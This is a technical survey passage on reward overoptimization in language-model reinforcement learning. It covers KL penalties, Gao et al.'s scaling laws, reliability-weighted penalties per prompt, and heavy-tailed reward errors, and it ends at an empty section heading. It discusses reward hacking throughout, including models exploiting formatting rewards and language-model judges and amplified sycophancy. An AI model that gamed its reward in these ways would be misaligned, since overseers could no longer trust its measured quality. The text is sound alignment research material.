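# Unequal optimization pressure across prompts and reward overoptimization

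## Reward models, the KL penalty and what makes a prompt difficult

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns to follow instructions from example answers. Most current systems then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a set of prompts, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score, or proxy reward, is only a stand-in for the quality that developers want, the true reward. With enough optimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model scores better on the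 proxy even for new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the true reward.

To limit overoptimization, developers usually penalize the model for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy from before reward training. They subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's. The penalty coefficient, β, sets how much they subtract per nat. The standard recipe uses the same β for every prompt, whether the prompt asks for a limerick or the answer to a competition math problem. But the trained model moves much further on some prompts than on others, and the proxy reward is more accurate on some than on others, so it is not obvious that one coefficient is the right choice.

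### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons. Labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with a single number as its output, to those choices. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the notation of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the probability that a labeler prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x is

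P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the labeler is equally likely to choose either. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the dataset, where y_w is the response the labeler chose and y_l is the one they rejected.

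This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If a reward model added ten points to every response to one prompt, the loss would not change. The comparisons therefore train the model to tell which of two answers to a prompt is better, but they do not determine how scores on different prompts compare.

The labels are also noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four responses. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on a task about positive sentiment and 46% on summarization. Pairs of similar responses were a particular problem because they often have no clear right answer.

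Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is used for tasks that a program can score, by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running tests on code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical definition, in which the reward is 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This removes the labelers' noise, but the reward is still a proxy for the true reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that rule-based rewards often add points for correct formatting, which a model can come to favour over correctness. When a simple rule can't score the answer, developers may ask another language model to judge it, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge.

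### The penalized objective and four ways to limit drift

Whatever the source of the reward r, the standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

averaged over prompts x, with responses y sampled from the trained model π. The KL term is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the trained model's own responses. A response that the trained model writes e times (about 2.7 times) as often as the reference policy π_ref did contributes a log-ratio of one nat. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the responses, it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers had not been asked to judge.

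The objective's exact solution is a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the better response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the worse one at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. The resulting KL divergence from the reference policy depends on how the rewards of the possible responses are spread, so it differs between prompts even with a single β.

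Most work in this field uses one of four methods, which limit drift differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, compares their rewards with the predictions of a second network, and shifts probability towards the responses whose rewards exceed the prediction. In RLHF, the penalty is subtracted directly from the reward, which becomes r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the reward model's score at the end of the response and spread the penalty over its tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. PPO also clips the ratio between the new policy and the recent one that generated the samples. Clipping slows the drift from the reference policy but does not limit the total drift.

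Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and scores each against the group's average. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much weight different prompts receive. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the prompt contributes only its KL penalty to the update. GRPO puts that penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the usual penalty term gives a biased gradient of the objective above. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* technical report (2025) describes a correction. Without it, tokens that have become much rarer than they were under the reference policy receive disproportionate, unbounded weight. The β in a GRPO configuration file is therefore not always the penalty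 per nat of KL divergence that the formula suggests.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It inverts the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, so that β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) serves as the reward, and fits the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the preference pairs. β scales the log-ratios inside this loss, and no term measures the KL divergence of the model's own samples. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the choice of β still clearly affected how far the model moved from the reference model.

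Best-of-N involves no training. It samples N responses from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The standard formula for the resulting KL divergence from that model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 0.6 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. The formula does not depend on the prompt, so best-of-N nominally gives every prompt the same KL budget, whereas training distributes it unevenly.

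### Adjusting one coefficient for all prompts

The idea of changing β during training is as old as RLHF for language models. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target and let a controller move β towards it:

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2), then β ← β(1 + 0.1 e).

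β goes up when the model has drifted further than the target and comes down when it has drifted less. With these constants, β can change by at most 2% per step. In one test, the target was 8 nats.

The KL in this rule is an average over prompts. If half the prompts had a KL of 1 nat and half had 15, the average would equal the target of 8, and the controller would leave β unchanged. The controller makes runs comparable, but it can't correct an uneven distribution of KL across prompts within a run.

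In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that practice later moved back to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models dropped the KL penalty altogether. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. In a project on terminal agents that Lambert co-authored, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. Researchers doing such work have shifted their focus to a different kind of drift, between the model being updated and the slightly older copy that generates its training samples.

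Developers have not settled on a KL penalty of zero for every domain, though. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL regularization, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. The paper presents no experiment to support this, and the claim is about whole domains rather than single prompts, but it is a first-hand report from a large training effort.

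### The shape of overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the main reference point for measurements of overoptimization. Human labels are too expensive to measure true quality at every stage of training, so the paper instead used the preferences of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao et al. held back 10% of these for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-series models against the proxies, using best-of-N and PPO, and tracked the gold reward throughout.

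Gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, best-of-N followed

R(d) = d(a − b d),

and PPO followed R(d) = d(a − b log d), where a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), after which more selection does harm. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, and so a later and higher peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it held up. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a budget that suits one method says little about the other.

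Part of the shortfall comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, only Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true reward. This fraction, computed over the responses to one prompt, is that prompt's reliability. Gao and colleagues note that this kind of noise can reduce the gain in true reward but cannot make the true reward fall. They attribute such falls mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores become inaccurate.

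"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" varied the coefficient β of the KL penalty in PPO and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the model had reached. A stronger penalty left the model at an earlier point on the same curve, as early stopping would, and did not raise the curve. This result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, as the authors warned. If it holds, choosing a single β for all prompts amounts to choosing when to stop training. A penalty that varied by prompt could stop at different points on different prompts, which early stopping cannot do. This would help only if the curves for individual prompts peak at different KL divergences, and a curve averaged over all prompts cannot show whether they do.

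### What later work has changed

Rafailov and colleagues also found the rise and fall in DPO and two related methods. They tested seven values of β and three model sizes on a summarization dataset, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward model. Gao's formula for PPO fitted these results too. Where β allowed a lot of drift, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

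*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) accounts for the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy without label noise, √log M fitted the peak gains with an R² of 0.992, but log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. These tests used best-of-N and reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training the model. K is again an average over prompts, so the law doesn't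 specify how to divide the budget among them.

Other findings suggest that KL divergence predicts overoptimization less reliably than the early curves implied. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, without a reference penalty, a model of 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at KL values where a smaller and a larger model did not. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models on creative writing with language-model judges and found that the weakest penalty they tried worked best. Peak gold rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. The stronger penalties gave no protection in these runs, but the estimated KL divergence at the peaks was below 1, so the runs may not have reached the point where further optimization lowers the gold rating.

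Raychev and colleagues also saw larger models peak sooner when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. The model with 8 billion parameters peaked around training step 130, and the one with 4 billion around step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that two model sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both results can be true because a larger model may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

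Whether the penalty does more than stop training early is disputed. Lambert's textbook states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues measured the opposite, finding a larger gap between proxy and gold reward with the penalty on. Of the two, only theirs is an experiment, though it covers one setting. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by dropping the penalty and steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where small changes to a response change its score a lot. This is some evidence that distance from the reference policy is the wrong thing to penalize on any prompt.

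### Three kinds of difficulty, and reliability

Difficulty is the obvious basis for varying the KL penalty by prompt. But researchers use "difficulty" for several different measurements, and a prompt that is hard by one measure can be easy by another.

When a checker exists, a difficult prompt is usually one with a low solve rate, meaning that few of the model's sampled responses are correct. The solve rate depends on the model as much as on the prompt, and it changes during training. When the reward comes from a reward model, a hard prompt may be one whose responses get low scores. This measure is less reliable because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine each prompt's overall reward level. A low average may mean that the model answers badly, or only that the reward model scores that kind of prompt low. In work on preference data, a hard example is a pair of responses that are difficult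 to tell apart, so the reward gap is small and labelers split nearly evenly. Difficulty here is a property of the pair, since the same prompt can yield both easy and hard pairs.

Nearly any response to the prompt "Suggest a name for a grey cat" is acceptable, and a sensible reward model will score most of them well, so the prompt is easy by solve rate or by score. But labelers choosing between "Ash" and "Smoky" will divide about equally, so that preference pair is very hard.

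None of these measurements shows how reliable the reward is. On the cat prompt the true rewards of the responses hardly differ, so most of the variation in a learned proxy reward is likely to be noise, and optimizing for a higher score achieves little. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the opposite case, generated tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify. One asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a short program can check a finished plan. The solve rate can therefore be very low while the reward is almost perfectly reliable, and a penalty meant to guard against reward errors need not be stricter on that prompt.

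A low solve rate is a warning sign when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. About one in fifty accepted answers is wrong on a prompt that the model solves half the time, but this rises to about two in three on a prompt that it solves 1% of the time.

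## What theory says about spreading a KL budget over prompts

With one penalty coefficient for all prompts, the spread of the proxy rewards on each prompt determines how far the model moves there. For simple reward distributions the resulting KL divergence has an exact formula, which makes it possible to ask whether one coefficient divides the KL well. (Several of the papers below write β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient. In the formulas here, a larger β always means a stronger penalty.)

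### How one coefficient divides the KL

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof of the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. For a single prompt with proxy reward r(y), define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

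β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the trained policy π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know the formula for π\* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

Some developers prefer to cap the KL divergence, averaged over prompts, rather than set a penalty coefficient β. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), the optimum under such a cap has the same exponential form as with a fixed β, with one multiplier for all prompts in the role of β. A single β is therefore equivalent to a single shared KL budget, and the optimization determines how much of it goes to each prompt.

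Now suppose that the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying that bell curve by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean higher by s²/β. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s². Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so they add nothing, and the result is

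gain in proxy reward = s²/β, and KL = s²/(2β²).

At β = 0.5, the policy ends up 2 nats from the reference policy on a prompt with s = 1 and 0.08 nats away on a prompt with s = 0.2, so a fivefold difference in spread becomes a 25-fold difference in KL. The formula doesn't depend on a prompt's average reward, so the policy moves no more or less on a prompt just because all its responses score low.

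Right-or-wrong rewards behave differently because they take only two values. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effect of β as a multiplier on the odds of a right answer over a wrong one. If the rewards are 0 and 1, this multiplier is exp(1/β) on every prompt, but the resulting KL divergence still varies widely with how often the reference policy was already right. The table shows KL divergences calculated from the formula for π\*, with best-of-16 for comparison.

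| Solve rate of the reference policy | KL at β = 0.5 | KL at β = 0.1 | KL of best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 4.56 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 2.30 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the stronger penalty, the model moves furthest from the reference model on prompts with middling solve rates. With the weaker one, it answers almost every prompt correctly, which requires a KL divergence of about −log(solve rate) nats, so it moves furthest on the prompts with the lowest solve rates. Whether a single β puts more optimization pressure on hard prompts therefore depends on its value. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, an accepted answer is most likely to be wrong on the hardest prompts, which are also where a weak penalty allows the most drift.

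These results describe the endpoints of an ideal optimization. For reasoning models, β is often so small that the endpoint doesn't predict what a real run does. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.001, for example, the odds multiplier is e^1000, or about 10^434. Jia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the ratio of reward gap to β set at 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy levelled off earlier at higher ratios, and the run with the lowest ratio learned slowly and finished with lower accuracy. All three ratios have practically the same ideal endpoint, so the differences must come from how training proceeded.

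Measurements on finished models at least confirm that drift is very uneven. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared reasoning models with the models they started from and found KL divergences that differed by orders of magnitude between models and between families of prompts. On one family of prompts, the estimates ranged from single digits to the hundreds. The reasoning models were trained in several ways, including by imitating other models' answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared β.

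### Best-of-N and ties

Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the rewards, not on their spread. If no two responses to a prompt have the same reward, a response's percentile u in that ranking is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The best of N samples has density N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the standard formula for the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N. For best-of-16, this is 1.84 nats on both the prompt with s = 1 and the prompt with s = 0.2, whereas a β of 0.5 would give 2 and 0.08 nats.

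For normally distributed rewards, best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 1.77 standard deviations. Mroueh proved that no method can gain more than s√(2·KL) when the rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. At best-of-16's KL of 1.84 nats, this limit is 1.92 standard deviations. Best-of-N therefore uses KL almost as efficiently as possible on any one prompt, but it can't move KL from one prompt to another unless N varies between prompts.

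The formula overstates the KL divergence when responses tie or repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the KL divergence of the selected output's distribution from the original never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that N samples are unlikely to contain duplicates. This is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers scored by a learned reward, but a right-or-wrong checker routinely produces ties. The last column of the table above assumes random choice among tied responses, and no entry in it reaches 1.84 nats.

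### How fast each prompt moves

Runs with little or no KL penalty usually stop long before any optimum. How far the model drifts on each prompt then depends on how quickly it learns there, which also depends on the spread of the proxy reward across responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed training with exact gradients and very small steps in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that a policy is likely to write, the gradient from that prompt almost vanishes, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the proxy reward under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, so cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

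They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models, with a stronger reward model supplying the true reward. After one epoch, the variance of a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward and 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy on the language model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in true reward, partly because one of the reward models had perfect rankings but deliberately compressed scores. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase in true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could decline.

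The experiment compares reward models, not prompts. But the vanishing-gradient result holds for each prompt separately, so within a run, prompts with widely spread scores should produce the largest gradients, at least early on. Wide spread is an advantage only if it reflects real differences in quality, because noise in the reward model also spreads scores.

The original GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes much of this difference between prompts. When rewards are normally distributed, this amounts to replacing r with r/s. One β would then give every prompt 1/(2β²) nats, or 2 nats at β = 0.5, however much its responses differ in reward.

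### Proxy reward per nat and true reward per nat

If rewards are normally distributed, k nats of KL divergence can add at most s√(2k) of proxy reward on a prompt, and the next nat adds s/√(2k). With a single KL coefficient β, the KL on each prompt rises until another nat would add only β of proxy reward. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the same trade-off, √2·s√k − βk, to bound what any policy can achieve when rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

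This division gains the most proxy reward possible for a given total KL. In the example with spreads of 1 and 0.2, a β of 0.5 uses 2.08 nats in total and gains 2.08 points of proxy reward. Splitting the same 2.08 nats equally between the two prompts would gain only 1.73 points.

But developers want true reward, and the division that maximizes it equalizes true reward per nat. The two divisions can be far apart. Suppose that the true reward on each prompt follows the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N,

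R = a√k − b k,

where k is the KL divergence on that prompt. Prompt A has a = 1 and b = 0.1, and prompt B has a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, so optimization helps less on B and does harm sooner. There are 26 nats to divide.

| Division | KL on A | KL on B | True reward on A | True reward on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13 | 13 | 2.31 | −1.16 | 1.15 |
| Best | 25 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
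| Reversed | 1 | 25 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −2.10 |

Under the equal division, another nat on A would add 0.04 and another nat on B would subtract 0.14, so shifting KL from B to A helps. The best division puts both prompts at their peaks, where another nat adds nothing on either. If more than 26 nats were available, it would be best to leave the excess unused.

Equal division does worse here than it could, because a budget of 26 nats is too large for it. A developer free to choose any equal budget would stop at about 5.4 nats per prompt and get 1.63 in total. Separate budgets are still better by more than a point.

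Which of these divisions a single β produces depends only on the proxy rewards, not on the true-reward curves. If the proxy rewards have the same spread on both prompts, the result is the equal division. If the spread is five times as wide on A, the KL on A is 25 times as large, which is the best division. If the spread is five times as wide on B, perhaps because the reward model is erratic there, the result is the reversed division, and training leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

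Applying this curve to single prompts is an assumption, since it was fitted to averages. The average can follow the curve even if the true reward never declines on some prompts and declines from the first nat on others. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for a single peak. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization intensifies, but the theorem doesn't supply the curve's coefficients. *EPIG-Tree* (2026), a proposal for allocating samples among branches of a partly written response, gives each branch its own version of Gao's curve, but describes that part of the method as theoretically motivated and still in need of testing.

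### Scaling the penalty by reliability

A more specific rule can be derived from a simple model of the reward's errors, though it is not an experimental result. The derivation assumes that, over the reference policy's responses to a prompt, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and that the true reward and the error are normally distributed with variances s_true² and s_err². It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that each prompt can have its own policy.

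The formulas for one prompt then become

- KL = (s_true² + s_err²) / (2β²)
- gain in true reward = s_true²/β

The proxy reward rises by (s_true² + s_err²)/β, and the share of this increase that is real is the prompt's reliability, ρ. Since another nat adds β of proxy reward, it adds ρβ of true reward. The best division makes ρβ the same on all prompts, so

β for a prompt = λ/ρ,

where the constant λ depends on the total budget. A prompt with half the reliability should have twice the penalty coefficient.

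This rule doesn't depend on difficulty. The average score on the prompt has no effect, and the spread of true quality matters only through ρ. The Hangzhou itinerary should have a low β and the name for a grey cat a high one. Setting the penalty by difficulty can work only to the extent that difficulty predicts reliability.

The rule's benefit over a single β is modest. Suppose two prompts have equally spread proxy rewards, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a shared budget of 4 nats. A single β gives each prompt 2 nats, for a total true gain of 2.0. The rule assigns 3.76 nats to the first and 0.24 to the second, for a gain of 2.33, an improvement of 17%. If the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the improvement is only 1.4%, and an error in estimating the reliabilities could easily cancel it. The large differences in the table above arose because true reward fell with further optimization, an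 effect that this model of error doesn't include.

A theorem in *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same conclusion for a related problem, steering a generative model with several imperfect rewards when the true one is unavailable. For a fixed prompt and weak optimization, the best reward to use is almost exactly the expected true reward given the imperfect scores. In the Gaussian case, this conditional mean is ρ times the proxy reward plus a constant. Multiplying the reward by ρ under a single KL coefficient λ produces the same policy as keeping the reward unchanged and using the coefficient λ/ρ.

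Because of this equivalence, a uniform β is right for a well-calibrated reward model, which already shrinks its scores towards each other when it can't distinguish between responses. Its scores are close to the conditional mean, so all of their variance reflects real differences in expected quality, and their reliability is near 1 even on prompts where the reward model has little information. A second correction for its uncertainty would penalize those prompts twice. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo the shrinkage.

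*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a pessimistic reward that corrects for uncertainty about each response. For normally distributed uncertainty, this reward is the mean score minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the reward model's uncertainty about that response. The correction can change which response to a prompt has the highest reward, which no change in β can do. But if the uncertainty is the same for every response to a prompt, the correction subtracts a constant and the policy doesn't change, while the reliability rule would still set a larger β on that prompt.

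### When the error is not normal and independent

In the formulas above, noise makes the model drift further for the same gain but never lowers the true reward. A larger β on unreliable prompts is therefore justified only if the KL budget is limited or drift is harmful in itself, for instance because it reduces the variety of responses or damages other abilities. Otherwise, the best β would be as close to zero as possible on every prompt.

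Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails. This guarantee no longer holds if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed proxy reward there are policies with an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

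Suppose, for example, that ordinary responses score around 0, and that one response, to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million, scores 10,000 by mistake. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 0.006 nats of KL and about 10 to the expected proxy reward. The probabilities of the other responses barely change, so the average true reward barely changes either. With a heavy tail, there is always a more extreme response that would add even more proxy reward per nat. A larger β on that prompt doesn't prevent this, because the KL it multiplies is close to zero.

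In the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, true reward returns to the level of the reference policy but does not drop below it. This can still be a decline if true reward rose earlier in optimization. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments with a KL penalty in which the gold reward at first rose along with a heavy-tailed proxy, then declined. The same happened when the heavy tail came from noise the researchers had added to the reward. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergence instead of KL gave a steadier relationship between the two rewards.

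Current reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have used 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light tails in the reward suggest, but don't prove, light tails in the error. But if the tails are light, errors that are independent of quality can't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that the responses the proxy overrates most are often bad ones.

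Even mild dependence between the error and the true reward can erase the gains from selection. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but its variance is 4 for responses within one point of the mean and zero otherwise. As selection for high proxy scores gets stronger, the expected true reward falls back to its starting average, because the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

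*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, under the optimal policy, the change in the average of any quality equals that quality's covariance with exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, divided by Z. True reward therefore falls below its starting level exactly when its covariance with exp(r/β) is negative. As β shrinks, the exponential gives more weight to the few highest-scoring responses. The covariance can therefore be negative at the β a developer uses, even if the proxy r correlates well with true reward overall.

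*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, which the reference policy produces with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third response has the lowest quality but the highest proxy reward. As β falls, the average quality under the optimal policy rises from 0.74 to a peak of 0.86 at a KL of about 0.6 nats. It then falls to 0.55 at 2.3 nats and approaches 0.4 as the KL nears its maximum of 3.9 nats.

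The squared correlation between proxy reward and quality on this prompt is 0.77 under the reference policy, so by that measure the reward looks fairly reliable. A sample of 16 responses would include the third response only about 28% of the time. This is a serious problem for the reliability rule, because a developer can estimate reliability from the model's current responses, but the location of the peak depends on responses that are still rare.

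### One network for all prompts

So far each prompt has had its own policy, but a language model has one set of parameters, so an update on one prompt changes its behaviour on others. Beirami and colleagues note in a footnote that the theory treats the objective prompt by prompt, while in practice developers can only optimize an average over prompts. The speed limit that Razin and colleagues proved applies to the reward on any single prompt, but its variance term is an average over the whole training set, because the other prompts also change the parameters. For results that needed exact control, they used a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt.

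A prompt's penalty coefficient therefore doesn't by itself determine how far the policy moves on that prompt. Raising β on a prompt with an unreliable reward weakens that prompt's own push away from the reference policy and strengthens the pull back. But if a thousand similar prompts with a low β all reward longer answers, the model will probably write longer answers to this one too. The stronger pull may also keep the model near the reference policy on similar prompts whose rewards are reliable. The more similar the network's internal representations of two prompts are, the less a difference between their coefficients can matter. This favours setting the penalty for groups of related prompts, such as a domain or a type of task, over fine-tuning it for each prompt. The formulas above don't give the size of this spillover.

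### The KL budget that preference data can support

The total budget also has a limit that comes from the preference data. The revised scaling law of Aouad and colleagues puts the gain in true reward at no more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K and M are again the average KL budget and the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), is the one that holds for normal rewards in general. The second comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt at hand. The data contain no information about any others, so the best that any policy can do is to pick the best of the responses it knows about, and the expected maximum of n independent normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n).

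The paper concludes that the KL budget K should be close to log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Because this value is logarithmic, ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats.

This model uses the same p for all prompts, but if p varied, the useful KL would vary too. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7 nats when 1% of the responses are relevant to the prompt, and 4.1 nats when 0.01% are. A request for a common kind of email would then allow about twice as much useful KL as a question about an obscure file format. This extension is not in the paper, but it is consistent with the reliability rule, since a reward model is likely to be least reliable on prompts unlike its training data.

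The experiments don't test a separate KL budget for each prompt. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and measured the average gain on 128 new prompts. Their results show that broader data supports more optimization on average. The fit stayed good, with an R² of about 0.95 or higher, when they added enough label noise to flip a third of the preferences. But they didn't report separate peaks for prompts that the data covered well and prompts that it covered badly, and setting a budget for each prompt would require that measurement.

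## Experiments with best-of-N and search on a fixed model

Dividing a KL budget unevenly helps only if some prompts can tolerate more optimization than others. The cleanest way to test whether they can is to keep the model's parameters fixed. In best-of-N, the experimenter sets the selection pressure on each prompt by choosing N, and the model learns nothing from one prompt that could change its responses to another. With a large pool of responses to a prompt, scored by both the proxy and the true reward, the experimenter can also calculate what best-of-N would return at any N smaller than the pool.

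### Beam search on easy and hard problems

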